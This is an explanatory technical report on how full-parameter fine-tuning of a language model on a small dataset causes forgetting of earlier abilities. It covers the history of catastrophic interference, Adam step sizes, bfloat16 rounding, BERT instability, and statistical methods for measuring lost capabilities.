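# Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on a small dataset: how much earlier capability is lost and how to keep it

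## What fine-tuning changes and what forgetting means

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already gone through a much larger round of training. Developers fine-tune language models to teach them a specialist subject or a house style, since most can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The new dataset may contain dozens of examples or hundreds of thousands, but in either case the extra training can damage abilities that the examples don't involve. When the damage is large, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, a problem they first described in networks far smaller than today's language models.

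The running example is a shop that fine-tunes a general assistant model on 48 replies written by its best customer-service staff. The shop wants the model to learn the replies' tone and refund policy. It also wants the model to remain able to do arithmetic, write French and produce spreadsheet formulas, none of which appears in the replies.

### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that each layer of the network multiplies its input by. Training the model changes its weights.

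The change follows a score called the loss, which is high when the model predicts badly. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The training program averages this over all the tokens in the examples at hand. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which states how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves each weight the opposite way:

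new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.300, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.280. Learning rates for language models are usually much smaller. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a rate of 0.00001 when they fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on 10 million tokens of mathematical text.

Each step usually uses a batch, a small part of the dataset, and the program averages the losses on those examples before it changes the weights. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. If the shop sets a batch size of 8, its 48 replies make 6 steps per epoch, so a training run of three epochs takes 18 steps. Most developers also replace the plain rule above with Adam, an optimiser (a method for turning gradients into steps) that keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of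 their squares, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. The learning rate still sets the overall scale of the steps.

Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text, training the model only to predict the next token. Supervised fine-tuning applies it again to pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, and the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens. Most assistants have already had one large round of supervised fine-tuning, called instruction tuning, which is why they respond to a request instead of continuing its text. Here, "starting model" means the model just before the new fine-tuning run, whether or not it has had instruction tuning.

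Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight in the starting model. The procedure doesn't assign some weights to refunds and others to French, and the loss is computed only on the 48 replies. If a step improves those replies but worsens the model's French, the loss still falls and training continues.

Who wrote the examples also matters. On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data is text from any other source, such as the shop's 48 replies.

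### Comparing the model before and after

Two quantities describe the outcome of a run. New-task gain is the rise in performance on the task of the fine-tuning, relative to the starting model; retention is how much of the starting model's earlier performance survives. Both depend on tests, and a test may be too coarse to register a change in the model's probabilities. KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the probabilities directly. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes x, it is

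KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

Take the question whether 91 is a prime number, and suppose that only "no" and "yes" are possible answers. The starting model, p, gives 0.9 to "no", which is correct, and 0.1 to "yes". After fine-tuning, the model, q, gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

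The value is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Both models still give "no" the highest probability, so a test that scores only the most probable answer would show no change. The order of the two models matters, and putting q first gives 0.31 with the same figures. Marek and colleagues put the starting model first, which is called forward KL, and apply the measure token by token.

The divergence doesn't measure whether the model got better or worse. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.99, the divergence would have been about 0.14, even though the model had improved. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data. Their definition is convenient for designing a training method because a program can compute the change without an answer key. This report uses the narrower, ordinary meaning of forgetting, which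 is a loss of ability.

### Where the problem came from

Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, used the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" for the general problem that a recognition system must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, yet stable in the face of irrelevant or often repeated ones. Grossberg (2000), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, illustrated the dilemma by pointing out that people do not stay indoors for fear that learning a new friend's face will make them forget their parents' faces. The question was whether artificial networks could learn new things without losing old ones, as brains evidently do.

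In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published an experiment suggesting that neural networks could not learn something new without losing what they had learned before, at least with the standard training method. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes their tiny network, which had 28 input, 50 hidden and 24 output units, or 2,600 connections. McCloskey and Cohen first trained it on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no errors. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums alone and kept testing the ones. The score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), reports that the score on the ones fell to 20% within the first five trials, to 1% after five more, and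 to zero by the fifteenth.

People forget more gradually than this. French compares the result with a study of human learning by Barnes and Underwood, whose subjects memorised pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then had to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, the network lost the old pairs abruptly.

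The network's 2,600 connections were enough to hold both sets of sums, since the same kind of network learned all the single-digit sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed the problems together from the start. It forgot the ones because of the order of training. French attributes this to the single set of shared weights that stores everything the network has learned. Learning the ones moves the weights to a combination of values that works for the ones, and learning the twos then moves them to another. Since the ones no longer figure in the loss, nothing keeps the new combination suitable for them. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to cases outside its training set, so one cannot simply remove the sharing.

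Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same with a different kind of task. The networks were trained on items one after another, as subjects study them in a recognition-memory experiment, and then tested on which they had retained. They quickly forgot well-learned items once they were trained on new ones. They also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones as learning went on, and often got worse. Scores on old items alone would have missed this second failure.

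Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the arithmetic network and confirmed the collapse. They used 16 ones and 16 twos, with no sum in both sets, and averaged over five runs. Correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of twos and to 2.8 after five. They doubted that the ones were really gone, so after 40 epochs of twos they trained the network on a mixture of ones and threes, which were new to it. The ones rose from 12.5% correct to 86.3% in three epochs and 97.5% in five. The threes improved at a similar pace over those five epochs, but the ones showed a clear advantage over the first 25. This advantage means that the weights had kept some trace of sums the network could no longer answer. French adds that later work found cases in which the loss went deeper.

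Hetherington and Seidenberg blamed the strict separation of the two training blocks, which they thought bore little resemblance to how children learn arithmetic. The separation does resemble fine-tuning, because the shop's run trains only on its 48 replies and never returns to the pretraining data. The dataset sizes are also close, since training on 17 sums was enough to make the network forget 17 others. The starting points differ, however. The arithmetic network began from random weights and had trained only on the ones before the twos were introduced, whereas a language model has already had very broad pretraining before it is trained on the 48 replies.

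In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported that relevant prior training largely protected networks from catastrophic interference. As French described the method in the workshop report *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, the network was first trained on a large body of items of the same type as those it would later learn in sequence, and interference then almost disappeared. The proposed reason is that in a domain with strong regularities, a large sample already captures most of the structure, so a new item fits what the network has learned and disturbs less of it. However, the prior training has to be relevant to the new items. The workshop results also measured forgetting by how long the network took to relearn the old items. By that measure, a network that gets an old item wrong but relearns it quickly has forgotten little, although a user would still get the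 wrong answer.

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks resist forgetting significantly more than networks that started from random weights. Modern architecture alone does not prevent forgetting. When Marek and colleagues taught a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. They question whether the stability-plasticity dilemma is a true dilemma. They argue that forgetting depends on whether the training objective includes anything that preserves the old behaviour, and on whether the model has spare capacity. Their transformer fits this account well, since it had the capacity but its training objective included nothing to preserve the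 earlier tasks.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 pairs of pretrained language models before and after widely used kinds of further training. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had led them to expect. Experienced teams designed that training, and much of it used datasets far larger than the shop's 48 examples, so applying the finding to the shop's run is an extrapolation.

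### Overfitting, forgetting and a change of manner

If the shop's staff dislike the tuned assistant's output, they may be seeing any of three faults, which people often treat as one.

Overfitting is a failure on the new task. The model reproduces the 48 training replies so closely that it answers new customers badly, perhaps by quoting a delivery date from someone else's order. When this happens, the loss keeps falling on the training replies while it rises on replies held back from training. A model can overfit without any damage to its French.

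Forgetting means getting worse at old tasks. For example, an assistant fine-tuned on customer-service replies used to add fractions correctly but now gets them wrong, however the question is phrased. This can happen even when its customer-service replies are excellent for both new and old customers, so the loss on held-out replies would not reveal it.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's style or format. Asked for a spreadsheet formula, a fine-tuned assistant might thank the user for getting in touch, apologise for the inconvenience and describe the formula without writing it out. An automatic test that looks for the formula would mark the answer wrong and count it as a lost ability. Harmon and colleagues found a real example in models whose developers had continued pretraining on very large collections of code. Asked who was the president of the US, such a model might respond and then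 continue into program code, often with answers embedded in it, which made it hard to extract its actual answer. Putting a few worked examples into the prompt reduced the problem, so at least part of the knowledge was still there.

The last two faults are not completely distinct. Keeping to a requested format is also a capability of the starting model, and Harmon and colleagues count the coder models' behaviour as weaker instruction-following. They also caution that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test fails to draw it out. So if the shop's assistant stops producing formulas, it makes sense to first ask again for the formula alone. If the assistant provides it, the model can still write formulas but has become less likely to give one when a customer simply asks.

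## How a few dozen examples move all the weights

In the shop's run of only 18 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001 (1e-5), a weight can move by at most about 1% of a typical weight's size. But nearly every weight moves, and together these small shifts can change answers that have nothing to do with refunds.

### How far 18 steps can go

Adam multiplies the learning rate by a ratio of its two running averages, not by the gradient itself:

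m = 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

v = 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m̂ / √v̂

Here g is the weight's gradient at the current step, m averages its recent gradients and v averages their squares. Both start at zero, so at first they are too small. Adam therefore divides m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ, where t is the number of the step, and the hats mark these corrected values. The factors 0.9 and 0.999 are common defaults. (The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

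On the first step, the corrected averages are g and g², so the ratio is either 1 or −1. Every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the learning rate, whether its gradient is 5 or 0.0005. Kingma and Ba, who introduced the method in *Adam* (2014), pointed out that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the steps unchanged. The first step is therefore as large when the model already predicts the shop's first eight replies well as when it predicts them badly.

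Few weights have a gradient of zero. When Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers), about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients at each step (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*).

On later steps, a weight's gradients often differ in sign from batch to batch, which pulls the ratio below 1. The ratio can also rise above 1, and Miahi and Belilovsky put its long-run ceiling at about 7.3 for the default factors. A weight gets near that ceiling only if its gradients stay close to zero for a long time and then suddenly become large. An 18-step run is too short for this, and their formula gives a ceiling of 1.13 at step 18.

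One learning rate per step is a fair upper estimate of how far a weight moves. At a learning rate of 1e-5, 18 steps move a weight by up to about 0.00018, which is 0.9% of a weight of 0.02. At 1e-4, they move it by up to about 0.0018, or 9%. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018 in five open models, so 0.02 is on the large side. For a weight of 0.01, both percentages double.

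Weights move much less in total than the sum of their individual steps, because successive steps partly cancel. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, at batch size 8 and a constant learning rate of 5e-6. After 50 steps, or 400 examples, the weights had moved by 0.14% of their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If every weight had taken all 50 steps in one direction, they would have moved by roughly 1.4%. By step 600 they had moved by 0.60%, about four times as far for twelve times as many steps. A model with 7 billion weights moved a similar distance, although about 4.5% of its weights never changed because they belonged to vocabulary entries that the model does not use.

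Extrapolating from these runs suggests that the shop's 18 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5 would move the weights by one or two tenths of a percent. The actual change may be larger, because the shop's run repeats the same 48 replies, so its steps may cancel each other out less.

### When the steps are too small to store

A run can also fail in the opposite way and leave most of the weights exactly where they were. To save memory, developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the formula

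gap near w = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

in which the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a weight of 0.02 the logarithm is −5.6, which rounds down to −6, so the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. A step of 1e-5 covers a twelfth of that gap, and rounding to the nearest number returns the old weight. The next step starts from the same stored value and disappears too. After 18 such steps the weight has not moved at all, even though the steps add up to more than a whole gap. A step of 1e-4 is more than half a gap, so rounding enlarges it to 0.00012.

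The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, apply the steps to that copy, and round to bfloat16 only for the computation. After seven steps of 1e-5 in the same direction, the copy has moved by 0.00007, which is more than half a gap, so the rounded weight changes. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative called stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average result equals the unrounded value. A step of 1e-5 would then move the weight by a full gap about one time in twelve.

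It is easy to train without the 32-bit copy by accident. According to Shiromani, a common setup loads the model in bfloat16 and then switches on the trainer's mixed-precision option, which does not create a copy. Shiromani ran supervised fine-tuning both ways on the same data:

| Learning rate | Movement after 50 steps, with 32-bit copy | Movement after 50 steps, bfloat16 only | Weights still unchanged after 600 steps, bfloat16 only |
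|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 0.024% | 0.003% | 99% |
| 5e-6 | 0.14% | 0.055% | 90% |
| 5e-5 | 1.2% | 0.89% | 36% |

Altaf (2026) ran into the same problem in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In a first round of full-parameter fine-tuning of two small language models, 77–98% of the weights never changed. When Altaf stored the weights as 32-bit numbers, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

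The training loss gives little sign that weight updates are being lost. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) used 454 demonstrations to fine-tune models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. At a learning rate of 2.5e-6, one model succeeded on 80.9% of its attempts when training kept a 32-bit (fp32) master copy of the weights, and on 5.1% when it didn't. Its training loss still fell without the copy, reaching 0.25, compared with 0.19 with the copy. At ten times that learning rate, the difference in success was much smaller, with 97.7% with the copy and 89.0% without it.

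These are robot tasks with thousands of training steps, and the effect on language models is less settled. Singh cites a small language model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The copy lowered the loss on held-out problems at learning rates of 5e-5 and 1e-4 but raised it at 2e-4.

If rounding leaves most of the weights unchanged, the assistant will still write good French, and the developer may wrongly credit the dataset or some protective method for the retained ability. Altaf recommends counting how many stored weights are identical before and after training. Singh notes that adding a 32-bit copy of the weights makes the effective steps larger, so a learning rate tuned without it may be too high.

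Saving the finished model in bfloat16 is a milder problem, because it rounds each weight only once. Shiromani repeated a published training stage that had moved a model's weights by 0.09%. Rounding the result returned 48% of the weights to their starting values, but it changed the update's effect on the model's outputs, measured relative to a random change of the same size, by only 3%.

### Why an unrelated answer changes

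Tiny changes to the weights can have large effects. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, a single step at a learning rate of 1e-6 raised the score of a model with 32-bit weights from 0.17 to 0.84 on 64 logic puzzles. The score of a copy rounded to bfloat16 did not change.

A model with two weights is enough to show how training on one input changes the answer to another. Let the model be linear, so that its output on an input x is w · x, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of x. Suppose it has to learn one new example with a given target. Its error is

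e = target − w · x

Under a squared loss, ½e², each gradient step adds a multiple of x to the weights:

new w = w + learning rate × e × x

The steps continue until the error is zero. Since all of them point along x, the final weights are

w′ = w + e · x / (x · x)

which one can check by multiplying both sides by x: the output on x becomes w · x + e, the target. The output on an old input z, which played no part in the training, has meanwhile shifted by

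w′ · z − w · z = e × (x · z) / (x · x)

A linear model with weights w = (2, 1) outputs 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 on the input x = (0.6, 0.8). If the target is 3, the error is 1, and because x · x = 1, fitting the target exactly adds x to the weights, making them (2.6, 1.8). This also raises the output on the old input (1, 0) from 2 to 2.6, although that input wasn't in the new training data. The output on (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1 (1.6 − 0.6 before, 2.08 − 1.08 after) because that input is at right angles to x.

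The shift grows with the error as well as with the overlap. With a target of 2.1 instead of 3, the output on (1, 0) would rise by only 0.06. Similarly, training on a text to which the model assigns low probability can change the model's other outputs more than training on a more probable text.

With 48 examples, the change in the weights is a sum of multiples of 48 inputs, so an old input is certain to be unaffected only if it is at right angles to all of them. A refund reply and a request in French are likely to overlap somewhat, because they share punctuation, names, numbers and the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. If the inputs were random directions in a space with billions of dimensions, they would hardly overlap.

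Adam weakens even the protection that an input gets from being at right angles to the training input. In the example, the gradients of the two weights differ only by a constant factor. Adam cancels this factor, so it moves both weights by equal amounts and reaches the target at about (2.71, 1.71) instead of (2.6, 1.8). The output on (0.8, −0.6) then rises from 1 to 1.14.

### From two weights to billions

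In a deep network, the output is no longer a simple product of weights and inputs, but for one small step a similar rule holds approximately. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. If ∇f(x) is that gradient for the new example and ∇f(z) the one for the old input, a plain gradient step changes the output on z by about

learning rate × e × ∇f(x) · ∇f(z)

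In the linear model, the gradient of w · x with respect to w is x, so the dot product of the two gradients is the earlier overlap x · z. When the gradients point in similar directions, the old output moves the same way as the new one, which may help, if the old answer needed the same correction, or do harm. When they are at right angles, a small step has almost no effect on the old output.

Shiromani measured effects of this kind on real models, using the weight change and the model's gradients to calculate the change in the scores behind each next-token probability. Those changes gave the KL divergence between the models before and after training, on about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chats, mathematics and code. After 50 steps at a learning rate of 5e-6, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B had a divergence 59 times as large as a random weight change of the same size would have caused. Shiromani's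 figures imply about 0.011 nats per token, against 0.0002 for the random change.

The size of an update alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A random change mostly falls in directions that hardly affect the outputs, whereas gradient steps follow directions to which the outputs are sensitive. The multiple fell from 59 to 8 by step 600, so movement of a given size mattered most early in training, and an 18-step run has only that early part. The average of 0.011 nats is still small compared with 0.23 in the prime-number example, but it may be spread unevenly across token positions. In the published models that Shiromani examined, a tenth of the positions accounted for 43–77% of the total effect.

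In the linear example, the final weights are the same for any learning rate small enough for the steps to settle. A rate of 0.5 halves the error at each step and a rate of 0.1 removes a tenth of it, but both move the weights along the same line, and only one point on that line fits the example. This does not hold in a deep network, where the direction of the gradient changes as the weights move and a vast number of weight settings fit 48 replies equally well. The learning rate, the order of the examples and the batch size all influence which setting the run reaches, so a larger learning rate could cause more forgetting even when the training loss ends up the same.

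### Short runs on BERT

Researchers saw the problems of short fine-tuning runs well before today's assistants existed, when they worked with BERT, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words. To use BERT as a classifier, developers gave it a new output layer with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network, usually for three epochs. On small datasets, runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the new layer's first weights and the order of the examples, could produce a good classifier or one no better than guessing. In 2020 two groups traced most of this instability to the optimiser and the number of steps, rather than to catastrophic forgetting or the small number of examples, which many had blamed.

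The version of Adam released with BERT left out the correction for averages that start at zero, and several popular software libraries copied that version. On the first step, the uncorrected ratio for a positive gradient g is 0.1g / √(0.001g²), or about 3.2 instead of 1. If the gradient stays constant, the ratio climbs to 6.6 by step 12 and is still 6.4 at step 18. Over the shop's whole run, the steps would add up to 107 times the learning rate instead of 18 times. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the limit on how much a weight of 0.02 could change would rise from about 1% to more than 5%.

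*Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared Adam with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples. One of these, RTE, has about 2,500 sentence pairs and tests whether the model can tell if one sentence follows from the other. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to chance. The correction greatly reduced the spread of results between seeds on the four datasets. It made no difference on a much larger dataset, because most of the training steps come after the ratio has settled near 1.

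*Adam Simplified* (2025) argues that the correction should be dropped because it only imitates a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises. Models pretrained with a well-chosen learning-rate schedule performed equally well with and without the correction. That evidence comes from pretraining, where the first few dozen steps are a tiny share of the run. In an 18-step run, a warm-up over the usual first tenth of training would last less than two steps.

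Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, separated the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the number of training steps. They cut three datasets down to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed across all three datasets. Accuracy on unseen examples was still lower than with the full data, so the extra steps did not fully make up for the missing examples.

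Zhang and colleagues also found that longer training usually helped. On one dataset they had cut to 1,000 examples, it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5%.

This is weak support for training the shop's assistant longer. Even the reduced datasets were about twenty times as large as the shop's, and BERT had to learn a new output layer from scratch, whereas the assistant can already write a reply. The extra steps were also meant to improve performance on the new task. Mosbach and colleagues saw no clear reason for a classifier to keep its ability to fill in hidden words, but the shop needs its assistant to keep its French.

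Mosbach and colleagues looked at where the forgetting happened. They took three failed and three successful RTE runs and tested how well each model still predicted hidden words in Wikipedia text. They then restored the original pretrained weights one layer at a time, starting from the top layer, nearest the output. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the old ability. The same upper layers were responsible for the much smaller amount of forgetting in the successful runs.

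The failed models had forgotten without learning anything, since their training loss had stayed near that of random guessing. Their gradients had almost vanished in the lower layers while the top layers kept changing. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failed optimisation had caused the forgetting, not the other way round. They also plotted the training loss between the final weights of a failed run and a successful run that had started from the same pretrained weights, and found a barrier of higher loss between them.

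A classifier may not need the pre-trained weights in its top layers. Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights in up to six of BERT's top layers with random ones before fine-tuning, and average scores in three-epoch runs rose on every dataset they tried. They suggest that these layers are too specialised in BERT's original task of filling in hidden words. Doing the same to the shop's assistant would ruin it, because it needs its top layers' trained weights to write text.

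## Measuring what the model has lost

To find out what its assistant has forgotten, the shop needs separate tests of the old abilities, and it has to run them on the starting model first. If the assistant scores 78% in French after fine-tuning, it may have lost nothing or 12 points, depending on whether the starting model scored 78% or 90%.

### Setting up the comparison

The shop keeps a copy of the starting model's weights and chooses tests of abilities that its 48 replies don't use. Arithmetic, French and spreadsheet formulas are obvious choices, but the list should be longer because training can damage unexpected abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven instruction-tuned models on legal and medical data, and compared each with its own starting model on about 30 benchmarks. One model of 80 billion weights, trained on legal data, gained 0.4% on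 MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, a large loss that testing on only those two popular benchmarks would have missed. The supervised runs used 60,000 examples, so the size of that drop doesn't predict how much a run on 48 would lose.

Thede and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows a required format or procedure. The shop would therefore test the model on spreadsheet formulas with both a carefully worded request and the casual one a customer would type.

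Everything except the weights should stay the same in both rounds of testing. This includes the prompts, any standing instructions to the assistant, the limit on answer length, the scoring program and the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks its tokens. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens for nearly all their models, and ran every test with at least three random seeds. They kept the prompts identical except for models that had only had pretraining, which saw a few worked examples first because they often gave answers in the wrong format without them. The shop's starting model is already an assistant, so the same prompts should suit it before and after fine-tuning.

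The shop should save every answer, because the most informative comparisons are between two answers to the same question.

### Counting lost and gained answers

The simplest measure is the drop in benchmark accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, extended it to a network that learns T tasks in turn. Their measure, backward transfer, is

BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ( R(T, i) − R(i, i) )

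where R(j, i) is the accuracy on task i after training on task j, and the sum runs over every task except the last. A negative value means that later training lowered the scores on earlier tasks. In one of their experiments, a plain network learned 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, with 1,000 examples each. Its backward transfer was −0.08 with one epoch per task and −0.40 with five. In the shop's case T is 2, with French as the first task and the 48 replies as the second, and the formula reduces to accuracy in French after the run minus accuracy before.

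In any such average, gains cancel losses. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the models item by item. For N items, they define forgetting and backward transfer as

F = (items right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (items wrong before and right after) / N

The drop in accuracy is F − BT, so gains can cancel out losses. Suppose the starting model answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and fine-tuning turns 80 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 70%, although F and BT are each 8%. If the losses are in French and the gains in arithmetic, the shop's French-speaking customers have a worse assistant. Even within a subject, knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. When Harmon and colleagues applied both measures to models specialised in code, some results that showed low forgetting by the drop in accuracy showed moderate forgetting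 by the item count.

Near-equal gains and losses are common, at least when developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six such schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy moved by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Gains can nearly match losses, even though only one of the three other options is correct when a model gets a four-option question wrong, because wrong answers change more often. The model's first and second choices tend to be closer in probability when it is wrong, so a slight disturbance is more likely to change its answer. In one compressed model with 70 billion weights, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed, against 13.2% of the wrong ones. On a test with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, those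 rates would give 30 losses and 53 changed wrong answers, of which a third or somewhat more would become right.

Fine-tuning also changes nearly all the weights, but it pushes them in a consistent direction, so its gains and losses may cancel out less closely. An unchanged average is still poor evidence that the model's capabilities have stayed the same.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are luck, and luck can run out without any forgetting. Harmon and colleagues estimate how much of F comes from this. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, each lucky guess then comes with three unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a has guessed correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the items. They multiply this by the share of wrong answers after training:

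chance term = (1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after)

corrected F = F − chance term, or zero if that is negative

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, and raw forgetting is 10%. The lucky share before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. The chance term is 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02, so corrected forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues use this example and report "about 6%", including in the version published at ICLR 2026, but their formula gives 8%. The chance term for backward transfer has the same value, so the correction lowers both figures equally unless one of them reaches zero.

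The correction is too small for a model that can answer most questions without guessing. Suppose the shop tests its starting model twice with no training in between. At 80% accuracy, the model answers 73.3% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it guesses afresh each time, it will be right and then wrong on 26.7% × ¼ × ¾ = 5% of the questions. The chance term is only 0.067 × 0.20, or 1.3%, so the formula would give 3.7% forgetting for an unchanged model. This happens because the formula uses the error rate over all questions, but a question the model guessed the first time is much more likely than average to go wrong the second time.

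The shop can measure this noise directly by running the starting model twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Harmon and colleagues checked their correction by counting only the items on which two runs of each model agreed. The two measures correlated closely across their benchmarks, and the overall trends stayed the same.

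The know-or-guess assumption also gives a ceiling on forgetting, because a model can't lose what it never knew:

maximum F = (k · a before − 1)/(k − 1)

After correcting for guessing, the most forgetting that a test with four options per question can measure is 73.3% if the starting model scores 80%, but only 6.7% if it scores 30%. A test on which the starting model scores close to chance is therefore of little use for detecting forgetting, even if its subject is important.

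Papers also use different labels for the same amount of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it affects fewer than 10% of the items, and moderate up to 20%. Thede and colleagues use the change relative to the starting score, and call a fall of 10–20% major. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 71% and it answers no new items correctly, this is low forgetting on the first scale and major on the second.

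### Whether a two-point drop is real

A small drop may only reflect which questions happened to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those the test could have contained, and recommends working with the difference on each one. Let d be the score after fine-tuning minus the score before, so that a lost item has d = −1, a gained item has d = +1 and all others have d = 0. The standard error of the average difference over n items is

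SE = √( variance of d / n )

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average.

Suppose fine-tuning loses 40 items out of 1,000 and gains 20. The average of d is −0.02, a drop of 2 points. The average of d² is 60/1,000 = 0.06, so the variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, and the standard error is √(0.0596/1,000) = 0.0077, or about 0.8 points. The interval runs from −3.5 to −0.5 points. Since it excludes zero, the drop is probably real. The same 2-point drop can be much less convincing:

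| Items | Lost | Gained | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 0.8 | −3.5 to −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 1.2 | −4.3 to +0.3 |
| 200 | 8 | 4 | 1.7 | −5.4 to +1.4 |

McNemar's test gives the same verdicts. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it in the form

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of items that only the first or only the second model gets right. Items on which both models are right, or both wrong, carry no information about a difference and drop out. With 40 and 20 the result is 361/60 = 6.0, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. With 80 and 60 it is only 2.6.

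If the shop had kept only the two averages, say 80% and 78%, it would have to treat them as independent. The standard error would then be 1.8 points for both 1,000-item comparisons in the table, and neither drop would be significant.

Sampling adds a second source of noise, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference between two typical models at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2–4 with pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce sampling noise, because that changes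 the behaviour under test and can increase the noise from the choice of questions.

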